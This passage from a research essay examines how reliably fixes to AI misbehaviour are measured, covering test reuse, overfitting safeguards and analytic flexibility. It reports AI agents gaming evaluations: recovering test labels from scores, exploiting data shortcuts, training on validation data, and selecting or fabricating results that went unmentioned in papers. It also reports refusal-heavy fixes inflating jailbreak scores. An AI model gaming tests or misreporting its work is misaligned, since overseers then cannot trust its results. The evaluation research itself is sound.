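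In the chat evaluations, the copy with the "good" documents did as well as or better than the one that had skipped the stage. The copy with the "bad" documents, which were stories about badly behaved AI, made similar gains, so the behaviour in the stories can't explain the improvement. Without that control, a developer would have reported that training on stories about well-behaved AI carries over to chat. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the topic of alignment more salient to the model. The study also doesn't show which kind of difference matters, because the evaluations change in format, topic and source all at once.

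The second study had a much more encouraging result. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Synthetic conversations from twelve domains made up 5% of the data for reinforcement learning (training in which the model tries things and receives rewards). A baseline model got the same amount of training with ordinary data only. On new conversations of the same kind, the model trained for these traits had a trait score of 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. Across 53 independently built evaluations, it did better than the baseline on 44, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

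In a stricter test, the 5% contained only conversations about health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. On coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating, its alignment score was 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the baseline.

To check whether the conversations alone would have this effect, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations. Refusals explain at most part of the gain. The trained model refused more often on the alignment evaluations (23.9% of the time, against 13.2%), but it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations in cases where neither model refused. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

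The gain still shrank with distance, from 20 points on the study's own trait test to an average of 3.6 points on the 16 of 53 evaluations that used data from real usage. If the published averages are simple means, the average gain on the other 37 was about 11.5 points. The evaluations measure different behaviours and leave different amounts of room for improvement, so distance may not fully explain the drop. But the real-usage figure, which is closest to what a developer wants to know, is less than a fifth of the figure from the study's own test.

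Jagadeesh and colleagues doubt how far these evaluations are truly out-of-distribution. Tests for deception and for cheating at code look different, but both may depend on a general tendency towards honesty, which the training directly reinforced. If so, this would explain the good results, and a fix could carry over to many tests that look unrelated. Their data gives this idea a little support. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of only 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but too little for one evaluation to stand in for another.

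The two studies used different methods, so they don't establish a general rule about distance. Rewarding a model for its own behaviour may generalize further than training it on text about how other AI systems behave.

### Fixes that worked on one benchmark

A fix can also fail on tests that look close to the one used to develop it. Chen and colleagues normally gave their agents three to five benchmarks to improve at once. To find out whether the number mattered, they had one team work on prompt injection with a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model did worse than before the fix. If each of these is treated as the independent test, the Open Prompt Injection result overstated the improvement by about 69 and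 83 points of headroom.

They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark:

| Benchmark the team optimized | Headroom closed there by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

They then measured each team's winner on the three scores the team had not optimized. The average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team, with one score rising and the other two falling. One of the three is the share of harmless prompts the model answers, so the average mixes safety with helpfulness. Even so, little of the improvement carried over when the benchmark changed.

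Scoring models on a single benchmark also rewarded them for refusing everything. On StrongREJECT, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many benign requests closed 95.2% of the headroom, compared with 43.1% for the methods they accepted. On HarmBench, the figures were 80.1% and 28.6%. The worst model complied with only 6% of benign requests, while the required minimum was 58%.

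For these fixes, two collections of disguised harmful requests behaved more like distant tests, and health advice and cheating at code more like close ones, though a person would probably guess the opposite. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions about distance, including those of a language model asked to pick the "significantly different" categories. Chen and colleagues write that it is hard to foresee how well a fix will generalize from a given benchmark, and recommend optimizing as many benchmarks as possible. In their main runs, with several benchmarks per failure, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The single-benchmark experiments covered only two of the ten, and the one on prompt injection had a single team, so it remains uncertain how often such a collapse happens.

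### When test queries are close to each other

Queries in a test can also be too similar to one another, in which case the test provides less evidence than its size suggests. Suppose a fixed model passes all 120 queries in a test the size of A3's, with six categories of 20 harmful queries each. If the queries were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 2.5%, because a model with a higher rate would pass all 120 less than 5% of the time.

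But queries in one category share an idea, and a model that resists one annoyed teacher will probably resist the next. Statisticians describe this with the within-category correlation ρ, which is 0 if the results in a category are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With k categories of m queries each, the effective number of independent queries is

n = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 120 queries carry about as much information as 120 / 6.7 ≈ 18 independent ones. Solving (1 − p)¹⁸ = 0.05 then gives an upper limit p of about 15% for the failure rate.

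| Correlation within a category | Effective number of queries | Upper limit for the failure rate after zero failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 41 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 23% |

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, not a measurement from A3. The calculation also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, that the correlation is the same in every category, and that the six categories are a random sample of all the ways to provoke the failure. The last assumption doesn't hold for A3, because an agent picks the categories deliberately. The limit is too pessimistic if the agent picks unusually hard categories and too optimistic if it picks easy ones.

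The formula is also an approximation, and the limit depends on how the failures are spread. If the model fails 41% of the time in 39% of all possible categories and never in the rest, the overall failure rate is 16% and the correlation is about 0.3. The chance that six random categories all come from the group without failures is then 0.61⁶, or about 5%, which agrees well with the formula. If failure rates vary more smoothly between categories, following a beta distribution with the same correlation, the limit drops to about 8.5%, which is still above A3's 5% target.

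Writing more queries for the same six categories barely helps, because with ρ = 0.3 the effective number cannot exceed 6 / 0.3 = 20, however many queries each category has. Spreading the same 120 queries over 30 categories of four works much better, raising the effective number to 63 and lowering the limit to 4.6%. For A3, such a test would remove about half of the categories from training, unless somebody else writes the extra ones.

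## What repeated scoring on one test does to the result

Even well-chosen cases lose some of their value as a test when a pipeline scores repeated versions on them and uses the scores to decide what to do next. A3 trained 30 versions per failure, and other agents make hundreds of attempts. How much this reuse inflates the final score depends mainly on the size of the test and how the agent uses the scores.

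### The luckiest of 150 methods

Suppose an agent tries 150 ways of curing sycophancy and scores each of them on the same 200 questions. Suppose also that all 150 are equally good, and that each produces a model that holds firm on half of all possible questions. The scores will still differ, because any 200 questions are only a sample. One score has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

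or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 150 independent scores lies on average about 2.65 standard errors above the mean, so the agent can expect its best method to score about 59%. On 200 fresh questions, the same method would average 50%.

| Equally good methods tried | Expected inflation of the best score, 200 questions | Same, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 points | 0.8 points |
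| 30 | 7.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 150 | 9.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 11.5 points | 1.6 points |

The inflation only about doubles with a hundred times as many attempts, but it falls to a seventh with fifty times as many questions. A3's OOD test is smaller than either test in the table.

The problem remains even when failure rates are low. Suppose 30 versions all have a true failure rate of 5% and are scored on a test of 110 queries, about the size of A3's. If their scores are independent, the best-scoring version will on average show a failure rate of 1.3%.

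In practice the scores are rarely independent, because versions of the same model tend to fail on the same questions. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so the 9.4 points become 6.6 for ρ = 0.5 and 3.0 for ρ = 0.9. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) uses such agreement between models to explain why heavily used tests have stayed more reliable than the theory predicts.

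The inflation is also smaller when some methods really are better than others. If the true quality of the 150 methods varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner's score is only about 3 points too high, and the winner is truly about 25 points better than average. Picking the best of many methods is then well worth doing, as long as the reported score comes from questions that weren't used to pick the winner.

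*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at how often ordinary tuning moves to settings that do better on validation data but worse on the test than settings it had already found. In about 60% of the tuning runs, this never happened.

### When each score guides the next attempt

The calculation above assumes that the agent wrote down all 150 methods before it saw any score. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with *adaptive reuse*, in which the experimenter sees how earlier models did on the test before designing the next one. For k attempts on n questions, the error of the best score grows roughly like √(log k / n) when the methods are fixed in advance, but can grow like √(k / n) under adaptive reuse.

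Blum and Hardt (2015) give an extreme example in *The Ladder*. Someone who knows nothing about a yes/no test submits random answers many times, keeps the attempts that scored at least half, and takes their majority answer to each question. Each of these attempts was slightly lucky, and taking the majority combines their luck. With 150 attempts on 200 questions, the majority answers would score about 68% on that test and 50% on any other.

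A fixing pipeline submits models, not answer sheets, so it can't do exactly this, but it does something similar when it combines several ingredients that each seemed to help a little. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who does this. Her data had 10,000 columns of random numbers and coin-flip labels, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. She had 10,000 rows for training and another 10,000 for a holdout set. She kept only the columns that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set.

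The test had 10,000 rows, which gives a standard error of half a point, but her result was still about 26 standard errors too high because she had checked each column once against the holdout set and kept the ones that happened to fit it.

### The reusable holdout

To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues put an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout set. She can do what she likes with the training data, but she can only consult the holdout set through the algorithm:

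1. The analyst submits something to check, such as the accuracy of a new model.
2. Thresholdout computes it on the training set and on the holdout set, and compares the difference with a threshold (0.04 in the experiment) plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, she gets back the training value. All she learns about the holdout set is that it roughly agrees.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, she has overfitted. She gets the holdout value with noise added, and the algorithm takes one unit off a fixed budget.
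5. Once the budget is gone, Thresholdout stops answering.

The noise provides *differential privacy*, which means replacing any single case in the holdout set would barely change the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore can't adapt her model to individual cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true value until the budget runs out. The number of questions she can ask grows exponentially with the size n of the holdout set, as long as the budget grows more slowly than n². In the simulation, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the useless classifier's accuracy. When 20 of the columns had a weak real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

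The proof requires far more data than a fixing pipeline has. Its formula requires about 5.8 million holdout cases for 150 questions, a tolerance of five points, 95% confidence and the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation and write that the proof's settings are not meant to be applied directly.

A pipeline would also have trouble with step 3. A retrained model may have memorised its training replies, which would make its training score nearly perfect, and almost every question would then use up some of the budget. The proof allows other sources for the first estimate, so the pipeline could use the model's validation score instead. But if the holdout set is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, the validation and holdout scores will differ because the cases differ, and this will also use up the budget.

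### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. If a new submission beats the best score so far by more than a margin η, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so competitors learn nothing from small fluctuations.

The proof works by counting the possible sequences of answers. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most about 1/η improvements, which leaves relatively few sequences. Each sequence leads a given competitor to one particular series of submissions. We can therefore treat all of these submissions as if they had been fixed in advance, and bound the chance that any of their test scores is far from its true value. With a suitable margin, the error of the published best score is at most of the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) after k submissions, even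 if the competitor is trying to cheat. No method can guarantee an error below the order of (log k / n)^(1/2). The guarantee covers only the best score, and competitors get no estimate for submissions that don't improve on it.

In a simulated attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels, ordinary scores became increasingly inflated, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the range that chance alone would explain. Blum and Hardt also rescored 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. There had been little overfitting in that competition, so this result shows only that the Ladder's protection barely changes the ranking.

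Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tried an even stricter version on research agents, which learn only whether each model beat the previous best. With at most T attempts and n validation cases, the j-th improvement has a margin of error of

ε = √(ln(2N / δ) / 2n)

where N is the number of ways to place the first j improvements among the attempts, and δ is the accepted risk of error for that improvement. For 50 attempts, up to seven improvements, 95% confidence overall and 5,000 cases, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. If we put 200 cases into the same formula, the margins are about 12 and 23 points. These are worst-case guarantees and the actual errors are usually much smaller, but on a test of this size the guarantee is of little use.

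### Nine agents with unlimited scoring

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents could score their work on the test as often as they wanted. The agents had to find ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one, which stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

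PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 started from different, deliberately vague suggestions, working in separate sandboxes but sharing findings and code. After five days and 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

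Wen and colleagues had removed the labels from the sandboxes. The agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR on held-out cases, some of them OOD. The agents could submit as many times as they liked, so, as Wen and colleagues write, "our test set is a validation set with an OOD split". In an extreme case, an agent trained a method with many random seeds (numbers that control the randomness in training), kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. This repeats the 150-methods problem in each round, because every new round starts from a model chosen for a lucky score.

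Some agents also recovered a few of the test labels from their scores. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and went back to using the same exploits.

Other exploits used patterns in the data. In the mathematics task, where the student judges whether an answer is correct, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. It then skipped the teacher and had the student treat the most common answer as correct. In the coding task, an agent grouped solutions by the language model that wrote them and identified which groups contained more correct ones. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such patterns but foresaw none of these exploits.

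These shortcuts also passed the OOD tests. The OOD math problems came from a different competition, and the OOD coding problems were harder than the ones in training, but the most common answer was evidently still a good guess there. To catch a shortcut, a test has to break the pattern that the shortcut exploits, and the test's designer can't plan for a pattern she doesn't know about.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company detected and disqualified the exploits. The 0.97 may still contain some ordinary selection luck, which is why the results on new tasks matter more:

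| | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences (used for the search) | 0.97 | not reported separately |
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Coding | 0.47 | worse than no improvement |

The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics, which luck on the chat test can't explain, so it had found a real improvement. Its 0.47 on coding was twice the human baseline but only half of what its chat score would suggest. These scores may be slightly too high because Wen and colleagues let the methods' settings be tuned again for each new task. The second method relied on what the student could already do without training, which was much less in coding than in mathematics.

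Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe one that had scored 0.78 on chat. They suspect the trial failed because the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak. A single attempt doesn't settle whether the approach works at that scale. Wen and colleagues conclude that future work should test agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

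### Why old benchmarks held up

If reusing a test seriously distorts its results, the effect should show up in the public benchmarks that thousands of researchers tuned their models on for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

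Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Newer models lost the least, which suggests that reuse didn't cause the drop, since their developers had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test. Each point of improvement on the old test went with 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the order of the models hardly changed.

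Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. Paid workers checked whether each image matched its label, and accuracy depended heavily on how many workers had to agree. Accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test with the images workers chose most often, and 12 points lower with images chosen about as often as the original ones. All of these images had correct labels. For a fixing pipeline, a small choice in assembling the test can therefore affect the score more than years of reusing it.

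The experiment can't rule out that reuse inflated all the scores by about the same amount. Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison because Kaggle randomly splits each test into a public part, which competitors can score on during the contest, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting, even in one with 35,000 submissions. Where the best submissions did overfit, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

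Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps, and these are more worrying for fixing pipelines. Their tests were very small or weren't split randomly. One had a public test of 90 cases. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, which resembles a test with many queries from a few categories. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against adaptive overfitting, about 100 times the size of A3's test.

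The good record of large tests has several explanations. Competitors' models are similar and make similar mistakes. Blum and Hardt point out that a researcher who only checks whether her new model clearly beats the old one is in effect following the Ladder. People also find it hard to exploit tiny score differences by hand. Agents can do that much more easily, so they might not behave like Kaggle competitors.

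### Research agents on large tests

So far, agents have mostly behaved like the human competitors when the test was large and they could not access it. Bertran and colleagues had Claude agents build models for eight tasks, from classifying images to training a small language model. The agents worked for up to several hundred rounds and saw only their validation scores, which stayed close to the scores on a separate holdout set throughout. When the agents learned only whether they had improved, their final models were as good as or slightly better than when they saw the scores, and on the five classification tasks the gap between validation and holdout was at most 1.9 points.

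The result changed when Bertran and colleagues let the agents read the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. They also made some validation sets smaller or added wrong labels. The agents then trained on validation cases, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Since several things changed at once, the experiment can't separate the effect of access to the data from the effect of the instruction.

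Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, studied what happens when agents draw their own splits. They used 30 competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents enter past Kaggle contests. In one version of their system, the agents divided the data and reported their own scores. In the other, the system made one fixed split, hid the labels, and kept a separate set for choosing the final model. The table gives the average position among the human competitors, where 100% is first place:

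| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents split the data and score themselves | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| Fixed split, hidden labels, outside scoring | 71.8% | 76.0% |

The agents gained nothing from two more days of work when they chose their own splits. Lucky splits made bad solutions look good, and sometimes a bug in an agent's scoring code produced a perfect score that misled the rest of the search. So a self-chosen test can also make the final model worse, because the agent keeps building on the wrong version.

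Under the fixed split, using the same score to guide the search and choose the final model did little harm. Hambardzumyan and colleagues got nearly the same result when they chose the model by a score the search had never used. Choosing by the true test score would have added about four more points, and earlier work on the same benchmark found that doing so raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 points. These figures somewhat exaggerate the loss from using another score, because a model chosen by its test score is partly chosen for its luck on that test.

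Bertran and colleagues' explanation for the good results is that most successful methods are easy to describe, as a type of model, a few settings and a training schedule. An advantage that depends on particular validation cases won't fit into a very short description, so they checked for overfitting by having a language model compress each agent's method into a very short prompt and giving it to a fresh agent that had never seen the validation data. With 32 tokens, the fresh agent matched the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. In the runs where agents exploited the validation data, the check (with 128 tokens) caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

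A developer could run the same check on a fixing pipeline by giving a fresh agent a short description of the fix and the training data, but not the test. However, the validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' main experiments had at least 5,000 cases. On a small test, a short description is a much weaker guarantee that the score isn't inflated. Identifying the winner among 150 methods takes fewer than eight bits, but with 200 questions, that choice alone can inflate the score by nine points. The check would also miss some of the exploits in the weak-to-strong study, because "pick the most common answer" fits into 32 tokens and works just as well for an agent that has never seen the test.

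## How many defensible choices add up to a favourable result

Trying many versions of a fix on one test can inflate a pipeline's score. So can the way the pipeline builds the test and reports the result, even if it trains only one version. *Analytic flexibility* is the freedom to choose among defensible ways of collecting, dividing or analysing data. Psychologists have studied it closely since the early 2010s, while trying to understand why so many published findings did not hold up when others repeated the experiments.

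### Four small freedoms

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. Going by their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others. The difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would produce one this large less than 5% of the time. Simmons and colleagues used real participants and ordinary statistics, and got this absurd result through a series of convenient choices, such as adjusting for the age of each student's father.

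They then simulated thousands of experiments in which there was no real effect. A researcher who fixes one analysis in advance gets a false positive in 5% of such experiments. The table gives the rate for a researcher who tries several options and reports whichever one is significant.

| What the researcher may choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcome measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
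| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

A developer who tests a fix has close equivalents of all four. She can choose which metric to report, when to stop adding test queries, how to treat answers the judge found ambiguous, and which query categories to leave out.

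None of this requires dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues blame the combination of ambiguous decisions and a wish to find a significant result. In about 30 psychology articles they reviewed, the limit above which researchers discarded reaction times as "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Each limit is defensible, so a researcher can easily convince herself that the one that gives a significant result is the right one.

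### Why one analysis can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this problem applies even to a researcher who ran only one analysis, if she would have run a different one on different data.

Suppose a researcher believes that people do better on a maths test when its questions are about a topic their political party cares about. If the pattern shows up only among men, she can explain that men are more ideological, and if it shows up only among women, she can explain that women are more sensitive to context. She runs one test either way, and it seems to follow from her theory, but which test she runs depends on the data. In Gelman and Loken's notation, she computes T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ stands for all her choices about the analysis. The usual error rates hold for T(y; φ), where those choices don't depend on the data.

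Two studies on the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal in the same year, compared different sets of days. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, and the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. Both found significant effects, and the first team said its choice of days was standard practice in the field.

A3's splitting agent makes one split, and there is no sign that it compares several. But its choice may still depend on how often the untrained model fails in each category, if it can see those rates, and that is enough to create the problem. Gelman and Loken say that flexibility matters much less when the real effect is large and the measurements are precise. The effects of a fix are often large, so a favourable split is unlikely to make a useless fix look good, but it can still greatly change the size of the reported improvement.

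### One dataset, 29 answers

Psychologists have also measured how much honest experts' results differ. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of this and nine did not. According to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), the teams' estimates of the odds for dark-skinned players ranged from slightly lower than for other players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times as high (2.93).

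In a larger study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Their answers again varied widely, and the choices that Breznau and colleagues could identify explained very little of the variation.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses. The data had six measures of support, for policies as different as pensions and housing, and at least two measures of immigration. Teams that picked different measures could disagree without either being wrong. Likewise, if a pipeline's fix improves a model by 54 points on one test and 20 on another, both numbers can be correct answers to slightly different questions. This becomes a problem when a report presents one of them as "the"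 improvement.

### Twenty-nine million possible tests

If A3 has 55 query categories and sets aside six for the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, the number of possible tests is

55! / (6! × 49!) = 28,989,675

or about 29 million. The rule that test categories must be "significantly different" from the training categories excludes some of these, but it leaves many open. The agent could set aside the categories with the longest conversations, the ones that combine the most tricks, or the ones furthest from the seed example, and defend each choice as the most different.

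An invented example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose the untrained model fails on 50% of queries on average, and the failure rates of the 55 categories are roughly normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 18 points. Suppose also that the fix removes 80% of the failures in every category, whether or not the category was in the training data.

| Six categories in the test | Before | After | Improvement |
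|---|---|---|---|
| Those the untrained model fails least | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| A typical random draw | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Those the untrained model fails most | 80% | 16% | 64 points |

The fix is the same in every row, but the improvement is four times as large in the last row as in the first. The final failure rate is also higher in the last row. A pipeline that has to get below 5%, as A3 does, would therefore look best on the easy categories, while one judged by the size of its improvement would look best on the hard ones. The fix closes 80% of the headroom in all three rows, so that percentage is a safer figure to report here, but only because the fix works equally well on every category in this example.

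Even a random draw leaves some uncertainty. With these numbers, 95% of random tests would show an improvement between about 29 and 51 points.

Deliberately choosing hard categories can also add an error unrelated to the fix. Some categories look hard partly because the untrained model happened to answer badly when the agent first tried them. It would probably do a little better on the same queries a second time, even without training. The "before" rate should therefore come from a new run after the split. A3 seems to do this, since Zhang and colleagues list a baseline evaluation in the same step as the split, after the categories have their first scores.

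### Agents with opposite beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied how agents use analytic flexibility. They took four disputed scientific questions, including the one about immigration and the welfare state, and gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief on one side. All agents working on a question had the same data and instruction to analyse it rigorously, and nobody asked them for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results in view, and then picked one of the 100 models to report.

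In the human study of immigration, researchers with opposite views on it differed by 2.8 percentage points in their average estimate of how much welfare support changes when the immigrant share rises by one point. The agents with opposite beliefs differed by 2.0 points, which Miao and colleagues put at 72% of the human gap. When they shuffled the immigration figures to remove any relationship with welfare support, a gap of 0.8 points remained.

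In the first round, agents with anti-immigration and pro-immigration beliefs got nearly the same results. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, and diverged further when the agents chose which model to report. In one example from the log, two agents got almost identical negative estimates from a simple model and reacted in different but reasonable ways. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs took the estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the one with pro-immigration beliefs suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and added a correction for them.

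Reviewers passed most of the reports. An AI reviewer, running on a different company's model, passed 137 of 160 (86%), with similar rates for both sides. Miao and colleagues also gave each of 40 reports to three human experts, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the reports (78%). The experts often disagreed, so a pass is only modest evidence that an analysis is sound. All reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99 analyses.

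Beliefs had much less effect in the experiment by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, who used agents to run nearly 5,000 analyses on three datasets, including the one on red cards. Agents supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often when the prompt openly encouraged them to search for a significant result than when it called the hypothesis implausible. But calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible, without encouraging a search, made only a modest difference.

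The two experiments used different models and questions, but their results may also differ because Miao and colleagues made every agent fit 100 models and pick one. Their agents barely differed in the first round either. A fixing pipeline is closer to their setup, because it makes many attempts, gets the results and has a target to reach.

### Easier benchmarks and the top of the list

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked directly at how agents choose tests. They examined two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. So that the systems couldn't recognize any benchmark, they invented a task of sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They made 20 benchmarks of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, listed them in random order, and asked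 each system to choose four.

When the AI Scientist v2 saw only the benchmarks' names, it chose evenly across the five difficulty levels, with 18.0% of its choices from the easiest. When each benchmark came with the best score that earlier methods had supposedly reached, the easiest level's share rose to 47.1%. The easy benchmarks had high reference scores, so the system may have been looking for easy tests, or it may have assumed that benchmarks with strong earlier results are better established, but the effect on the reported score would be the same either way.

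Agent Laboratory chose benchmarks without regard to difficulty. It took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, and still did so in 79.6% without the reference scores.

Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems choose which of several results to report. They took five finished experiments that ranked the same way on training, validation and test scores, then reversed the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. A system that ignores test scores would choose the same experiment after the reversal as before it.

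| | Picks the experiment with the worst training and validation scores | Same, after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0% | 49% |

Both systems therefore let test scores influence what they report, and the influence is very strong in The AI Scientist v2. This brings back the inflation that comes from picking the best of many scores.

Other results count against deliberate gaming. Luo and colleagues found no case in which a system trained on the test data. They also gave the systems two equally valid metrics and added wrong labels to the test data, which lowered one metric more than the other. Agent Laboratory's choice mostly depended on the order in which the instructions listed the metrics. With one metric listed first, it reported that metric alone in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the other would have looked better. With the other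 listed first, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs and only the more flattering metric in the remaining three. A system choosing metrics to improve its apparent results would have picked the more flattering one far more often.

Some of the careless behaviour still produced impossible scores. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, apparently because that was easier to compute. Its papers did not always mention this. Three of these runs reported 100% accuracy on a task where wrong labels should have limited accuracy to 70% or 80%.

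Both systems date from 2025 and ran on much weaker models than today's, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. But A3's splitting agent also picks from a list. If the list follows the order in which A3 wrote the categories, an agent that favours the top would choose categories close to the seed example, and the test would be too easy. Shuffling the list before every split would prevent this with no downside.

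### Reporting many splits

A developer can fix the test in advance, as in preregistration, so that the agent doesn't choose it. Or she can leave the choice open and show how much the result depends on it. In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers run all the defensible analyses they can think of and publish the whole range of results.

Miao and colleagues used their agents to do this for the immigration question. For about $100, they collected over 6,000 models from agents with positive, negative and neutral views, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The result depended heavily on how an agent measured immigration. Models that used the number of immigrants already in a country mostly gave negative estimates, while models that used the number arriving were much more likely to give positive ones.

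To describe where a published result lies in such a range, they propose the *m-value* (short for multiverse value). If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones, then

m = 2 × min{ Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀) }

An m-value of 0.05 means that the result is among the most extreme 5% of those that different analyses of the same data would give. A p-value instead concerns what would happen if the same analysis were run on new data. Among 897 results from 42 of the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if analyses were chosen at random. Among the statistically significant results, the share was 40%.

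Miao and colleagues suggest extending the method to the choice of benchmarks and metrics in AI evaluation. For A3's split, part of this requires no training. The experiment log contains the untrained model's failure rate for every category, so anyone with the log can draw thousands of random six-category tests and see where the chosen one falls. In the invented example, the six hardest categories make up the most extreme of 29 million possible tests, and their m-value is practically zero. The split isn't necessarily wrong, because a developer may have good reasons to want a hard test, but readers can tell from the m-value that the improvement on it is not typical.

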